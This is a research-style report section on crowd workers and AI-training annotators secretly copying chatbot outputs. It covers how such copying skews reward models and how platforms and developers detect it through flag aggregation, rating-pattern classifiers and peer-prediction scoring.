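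Prolific's own estimate is close to that of Sehgal and colleagues. Prolific's *Methodological justification pack* reports that an internal audit in January 2026 flagged 0.8% of responses for AI-generated content. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because Prolific counted flagged responses, whereas Sehgal and colleagues looked at the chats and included bounded responses.

### Judging workers by their history

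When AI assistance is rare, a check on a single submission will often be wrong when it flags one. Gordon reports a 0.6% false-positive rate for Prolific's check on written answers. If a check with this rate catches half of all assisted submissions, and 1% of submissions are assisted, only 46% of its flags will be right. Gordon also reports that 98.7% of the check's flags were right in testing, but given the 0.6% rate, at least 31% of the test answers must have come from AI.

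A platform can do much better by adding up the flags on each account. Suppose it reviews everyone who gets ten or more flags in 500 submissions. A worker who uses ChatGPT on 5.5% of submissions, like the 21 heaviest users, would average about 17 flags and would reach ten about 97% of the time. A worker who never uses it would average three and would reach ten about once in 1,000 times. Everyone else in the study used it on an average of 0.4% of submissions, and a worker at that rate would still have a less than 1% chance of reaching ten.

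A researcher who sees one submission from each worker cannot vet workers across studies, so the platform has to. Sehgal and colleagues recommend this and point to CloudResearch's approved list, which already combines evidence from many studies. They also want checks to cover bounded responses, such as ratings and multiple-choice answers, because workers who use ChatGPT mainly for these would otherwise rarely be flagged.

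The calculation assumes that false flags fall on workers at random. But someone who always drafts answers in another program and pastes them in could fail the check repeatedly. The platform would therefore need to look at the evidence, or ask the worker, before closing the account.

It is also unclear how early a platform could identify the heaviest users. Sehgal and colleagues ranked workers using data from the whole period and didn't test whether early submissions predicted later ones. The 21 workers averaged about 3,900 submissions each, so a platform that recognised them after 500 could still prevent most of their assisted submissions. But if it closed their accounts, it would also lose about 17 unassisted submissions for every assisted one it prevented.

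## Model outputs in annotation and preference data

A survey participant who copies an answer from a chatbot distorts one study, but an annotator who does the same with feedback data can affect the answers that a finished model gives to everyone. Workers already ask chatbots about matters of opinion. Sehgal and colleagues found assisted submissions on Prolific, of which 52.6% included a bounded response and 55.1% involved something subjective or personal, such as a preference or an evaluation.

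### How copied choices change a reward model

Some annotators write demonstrations, which are example answers that a model learns to imitate. If an annotator pastes in a chatbot's answer, the model learns that chatbot's style and mistakes directly.

Other annotators compare or rank answers, and developers usually fit a reward model to their choices. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Copied choices therefore matter for these methods too.

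A reward model usually gives each answer a score $r$. The difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores until these chances match the recorded choices as well as possible.

Suppose annotators see many pairs in which one answer is longer but no better. People choose the longer answer 40% of the time, and a chatbot chooses it 90% of the time. The table shows what happens when some annotators copy the chatbot or click at random. The reward difference is the longer answer's score minus the shorter one's.

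| Share copied or random | Longer answer chosen, with copying | Reward difference | Longer answer chosen, with random clicks | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 10% | 45% | −0.20 | 41% | −0.36 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 42% | −0.32 |
| 30% | 55% | +0.20 | 43% | −0.28 |

With 30% copying, the reward model scores longer answers higher, although most people prefer shorter ones. Random clicks only weaken the human preference in the data, because they are equally likely to land on either answer. Collecting 10,000 comparisons instead of 100 reduces the sampling error from about 5 percentage points to 0.5, but 20% copying still shifts the result by 10 points.

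At the 1% rate of assistance on Prolific, the shift in this example would be only half a point. Copying is therefore a serious problem only if it is much more common in annotation work, or if a few heavy users label a large part of a dataset.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. An annotator who asks a chatbot to judge a model from the same developer could therefore reinforce habits that the developer hired people to correct.

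Human annotators also make errors that don't cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could also push annotators' choices in a consistent direction. A developer who finds a systematic bias in the labels therefore can't assume that a chatbot caused it.

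### Crowd workers who summarise text

The first estimate of chatbot use in this kind of work came from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023). The researchers paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. GPTZero had detected only six of ten ChatGPT summaries in a trial, so they trained their own classifier on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT and ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. It was 97% accurate even on summaries of abstracts absent from its training data.

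The classifier flagged 21 of the workers' 46 summaries at an ordinary threshold and 15 at a strict one, which gives the published range of 33% to 46%. The keystroke records supported these results, since the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. Most of the summaries flagged at the strict threshold shared little wording with the original abstract, so the workers had probably not just pasted pieces of it. But with so few summaries, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

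Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task with 168 Prolific workers that July and estimated that 33% to 35% had used a model (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). The classifier flagged 55% of summaries by workers who had copied text and 9% of the others. If all the flags on the other summaries were false positives, and the false-positive rate was the same for workers who had copied text, the true share would be about 27%.

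They then randomly assigned 720 more workers to nine versions of the task. Some versions asked workers not to use a chatbot, and some made it harder by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. The table shows estimated chatbot use in six of the nine versions, in percent. The last column counts only workers who finished implausibly fast or pasted in pieces of ChatGPT's web page.

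| Direct request not to use a chatbot | Obstacle | Classifier | Workers' own reports | Clearest traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 27.6 | 15.8 | 10.9 |
| Yes | None | 24.0 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| No | Image | 21.5 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| No | No copy and paste | 24.1 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Yes | Image | 15.9 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Yes | No copy and paste | 15.8 | 9.1 | 0.0 |

Asking workers not to use a chatbot, combined with an obstacle to using one, nearly halved the classifier's estimate of chatbot use. The request alone cut self-reported use by four fifths but the classifier's estimate by only about an eighth, so it may have discouraged workers from admitting they used a chatbot more than from using one. Each version had only about 80 workers, so the small differences are uncertain. A vaguer request, for workers to use their own words, had no significant effect.

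Prolific's claim that asking workers not to use chatbots reduces use from 10.9% to 7.1% is based on the last column, which misses most chatbot use. The zero at the bottom of that column is also misleading, because workers who cannot paste cannot leave pieces of ChatGPT's page in their answers even if they use it.

Summaries that the classifier attributed to a chatbot were much more alike than the others, but they kept more of the abstracts' important keywords (40.1% compared with 31.2%). A developer who checked only each summary's quality would tend to keep those attributed to a chatbot and lose variety.

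These rates are three years old, and the researchers chose the task partly because chatbots do it easily. In mid-2025, the keystroke studies in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used different tasks and found suspicious answers from about 9% of participants. There is no comparable recent figure for paid annotation, only reports from people who buy or do the work.

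### Reports from researchers and labelling firms

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 38 had used the answers to train machine learning models, and 44 had noticed chatbot use. The count of 44 depends on how carefully the researchers looked and does not measure the share of bad data. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported chatbot use more often.

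Of those 44 researchers, 25 excluded the suspect answers, but six kept at least some without a label. Thirteen took no action against the workers. Only five had used an automated detector, and most relied on writing style or unusually fast work.

Firms that supply annotators to AI developers generally forbid chatbots. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. One document describes projects with more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the contractors interviewed said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and provided what appeared to be a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a labelling firm that employed two of the three, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

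The documents tell reviewers, who check other contractors' work, not to use GPTZero or any other detector because such tools are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, typical chatbot punctuation and very fast work, and should judge the overall pattern. They should never tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would help the contractor hide it next time. This secrecy is a sensible response to paid evasion, but it makes it hard for an honest contractor to answer an accusation.

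A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox they sometimes picked answers at random or deliberately chose the worst one. A check for chatbot use would miss both, and the deliberately bad choices would do more damage than the random ones because they consistently favour worse answers.

According to Futurism, internal documents from Scale AI, another large labelling firm, describe "spam" from contributors to a Google project between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, false information and text generated with GPT. None of these reports gives a rate, and labelling firms have a commercial reason not to publish one.

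### When developers choose a model as the judge

Some developers openly use models as annotators. Wang and colleagues describe two well-known datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, in which GPT-4 made the comparisons. They consider GPT-4's comparisons better than careless human work but worse than good human work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) recommends using advanced models to label maths and coding questions, on the grounds that they are more reliable than human annotators for these questions.

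In these cases the developer knows which labels came from which model, can measure that model's biases, and can remove its labels later. When annotators secretly copy model outputs, the developer pays for human judgement and may then use the labels to check whether a model agrees with people.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested what happens when annotators can see a model's suggestion. Across more than 7,000 annotations of subjective material, the 410 annotators often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. Models evaluated against these labels scored higher. The suggestions were part of the task, but annotators who secretly consult a chatbot probably adopt its view in much the same way. Secret copying could therefore make a model look closer to human judgement than it is.

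### Evidence from a click

A preference label is often just a click, which gives a text detector nothing to analyse. If an annotator asks a chatbot to choose and copies only its choice, any watermark in the chatbot's reply is lost. Wang and colleagues barred their annotators from using chatbots and required them to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. This provides a little text to check, but an annotator could still take the choice from a chatbot and write the justification themselves.

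Timing is weak evidence too. In the summarising experiment, workers who admitted using a chatbot took 21.9% less time on average. But the 2025 version of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that the time saved was no longer statistically significant when the task included an obstacle. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, visible suggestions did not make annotators faster. An annotator who chooses between two long answers very quickly can't have read them, whether or not they used a chatbot.

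Questions with known answers still catch people who click at random, but they have the same weakness as attention checks in surveys, which chatbots nearly always pass.

Developers also check whether annotators agree with each other, but this check can favor labels copied from a chatbot. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per pair of answers, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three ratings closest to each other and averaged them. Suppose two people rate a pair −1 and 1, and two others copy a rating of 2 from a chatbot. The rule discards the −1 and averages the rest to 1.67, which rounds to 2. The first two people's ratings alone average 0, which would have excluded the pair from training. The rule is a reasonable protection against careless annotators, but it assumes that their errors are unrelated.

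Agreement with a chatbot is not good evidence of copying either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with human coders on texts from 14 published papers, and with 165 online workers who could not copy or paste. The models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while the online workers agreed with them less. A careful annotator may therefore match a chatbot's labels more often than a careless one, so removing the workers whose labels are closest to the chatbot's could remove the best ones.

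### Biases in a series of ratings

The answers a chatbot prefers can still form a recognisable pattern. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, built a detector that uses only the answers and the ratings they received. It measures features such as each answer's length, vocabulary and sentence structure, and uses a small language model to rate the answer's style. A classifier then learns how chatbots' ratings depend on these features, for instance that chatbots favour long or confident answers. When several ratings come from one source, the detector adds up the evidence from each.

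The researchers report F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. Random guessing scored about 50% in their tests. On comparisons from the HelpSteer3 dataset, the detector's F1 rose from 63.9% with one rating to 85.0% with 16, so evidence accumulates across ratings, as the theory of many samples predicts.

Much of this evidence is in the details of the ratings. When Li and colleagues reduced the scale to which answer was better, without how much better, F1 fell from 72.9% to 57.7%, so a plain choice between two answers is a particularly hard case. With several ratings per answer, F1 was 99.8% when all the copied ratings came from one model, but fell to 66.9% when the researchers mixed ratings from up to ten. Annotators can use any chatbot, so the lower figure is more realistic.

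Ratings were also harder to detect if they came from models that score highly on LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, so this method will probably become less effective as models improve. Votes on ranking sites are clicks too, and no site appears to have published an estimate of how many visitors let a chatbot choose their vote.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores workers by how informative their answers are about other workers' answers, so it doesn't require known correct answers. A simple version takes the rate at which two workers agree on the same question and subtracts the rate at which their answers match on different questions. Two workers who always click "A" match every time in both cases, so they score zero.

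This fails when two workers copy the same chatbot, because their choices then match on each question without any human judgement. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, correct for this by having a model label the questions too. They then compare answers only among questions that got the same label from the model. For a choice between two options, the expected score is

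$$S=\sum_k P(Z=k)\,\bigl[P(\text{agree on same question}\mid Z=k)-P(\text{agree on different questions}\mid Z=k)\bigr],$$

where $Z$ is the model's label. On a scale with more options, two different labels also count as agreement if they occur together more often than chance would produce.

Suppose that, on the questions where the model chooses A, two honest annotators each choose A 70% of the time. By chance they would agree 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$). If they actually agree on 70% of the questions, their score is 0.12 ($0.70-0.58$), because they have both noticed something about the answers that the model's label doesn't capture. Two annotators who copy the model always choose A, so they agree 100% of the time whether their answers are to the same question or different ones, and their score is zero. A copier and an honest annotator agree 70% of the time in both cases, so they also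 score zero.

In practice, copiers may score above zero. A chatbot does not always give the same answer twice, so two copiers can agree in ways that the developer's own sample of labels does not predict. The strongest guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove requires almost no such leftover agreement, either between copiers or between a copier and the truth. Their tests with five models showed that this requirement is usually not met.

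A weaker guarantee requires only that two honest workers share more information, beyond the model's label, than two copiers or a copier and an honest worker. This condition generally held when the developer used the same model as the copiers. The guarantee protects only against workers who, on each question, give their own judgement, copy or guess. Workers who form their own view and then combine it with the chatbot's can sometimes score higher than honest ones, but this takes more effort than honest work, so it is an unlikely way to cheat for money.

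Zhang and colleagues tested the method on existing labels from Mechanical Turk and Prolific, replacing some workers with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4 on every question. Others answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. The table shows the average AUROC for telling cheats from the original workers.

| Score based on | Hateful comments | Offensive comments | Toxic comments | Preferences between answers |
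|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Agreement beyond chance | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Estimated error rate of each worker | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Agreement on labels that differ from the model's | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Agreement beyond chance, given the model's label | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The new method helps most with preference data, which is used to train reward models. It was also more reliable there. In the worst tenth of trials, its AUROC was 0.77 or lower, while each of the other methods scored 0.45 or lower, which is worse than guessing. In most of the tests, having a model's labels for half the questions was enough for the method to beat an ordinary measure of agreement beyond chance.

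An AUROC of 0.85 is too low to justify dismissing people automatically. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest workers would catch about 43% of the cheaters. Some workers counted as honest in the original data may have cheated, which would make the method look worse than it is. But the simulation may also make it look better than it is, because the simulated copiers used GPT-4 for every question, while real workers probably copy only some of their labels, from newer models that the developer would have to guess.

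*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a related score for written answers to evaluate and train models. An answer earns credit if it helps another model predict a third party's answer. Applying this score to annotators would require the same correction for what a chatbot would have written.

### Accounts and their owners

The detector for ratings and the peer prediction score both need many labels from the same person. In the preference data that Zhang and colleagues used, workers had labelled an average of about 180 comparisons each. A labelling firm can collect far more over a worker's history, and it can look for a sudden change in how that worker's labels relate to those of other workers or of a chatbot. A developer who receives the final labels without worker identifiers can't do this.

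An account's long history is useful only if the same person keeps using the account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including accounts at Scale AI's Outlier. The buyer inherits the original owner's record, so a firm that trusts the record may check the buyer less closely than it would a new worker. Repeated identity checks, like those on Prolific, would make such sales harder.
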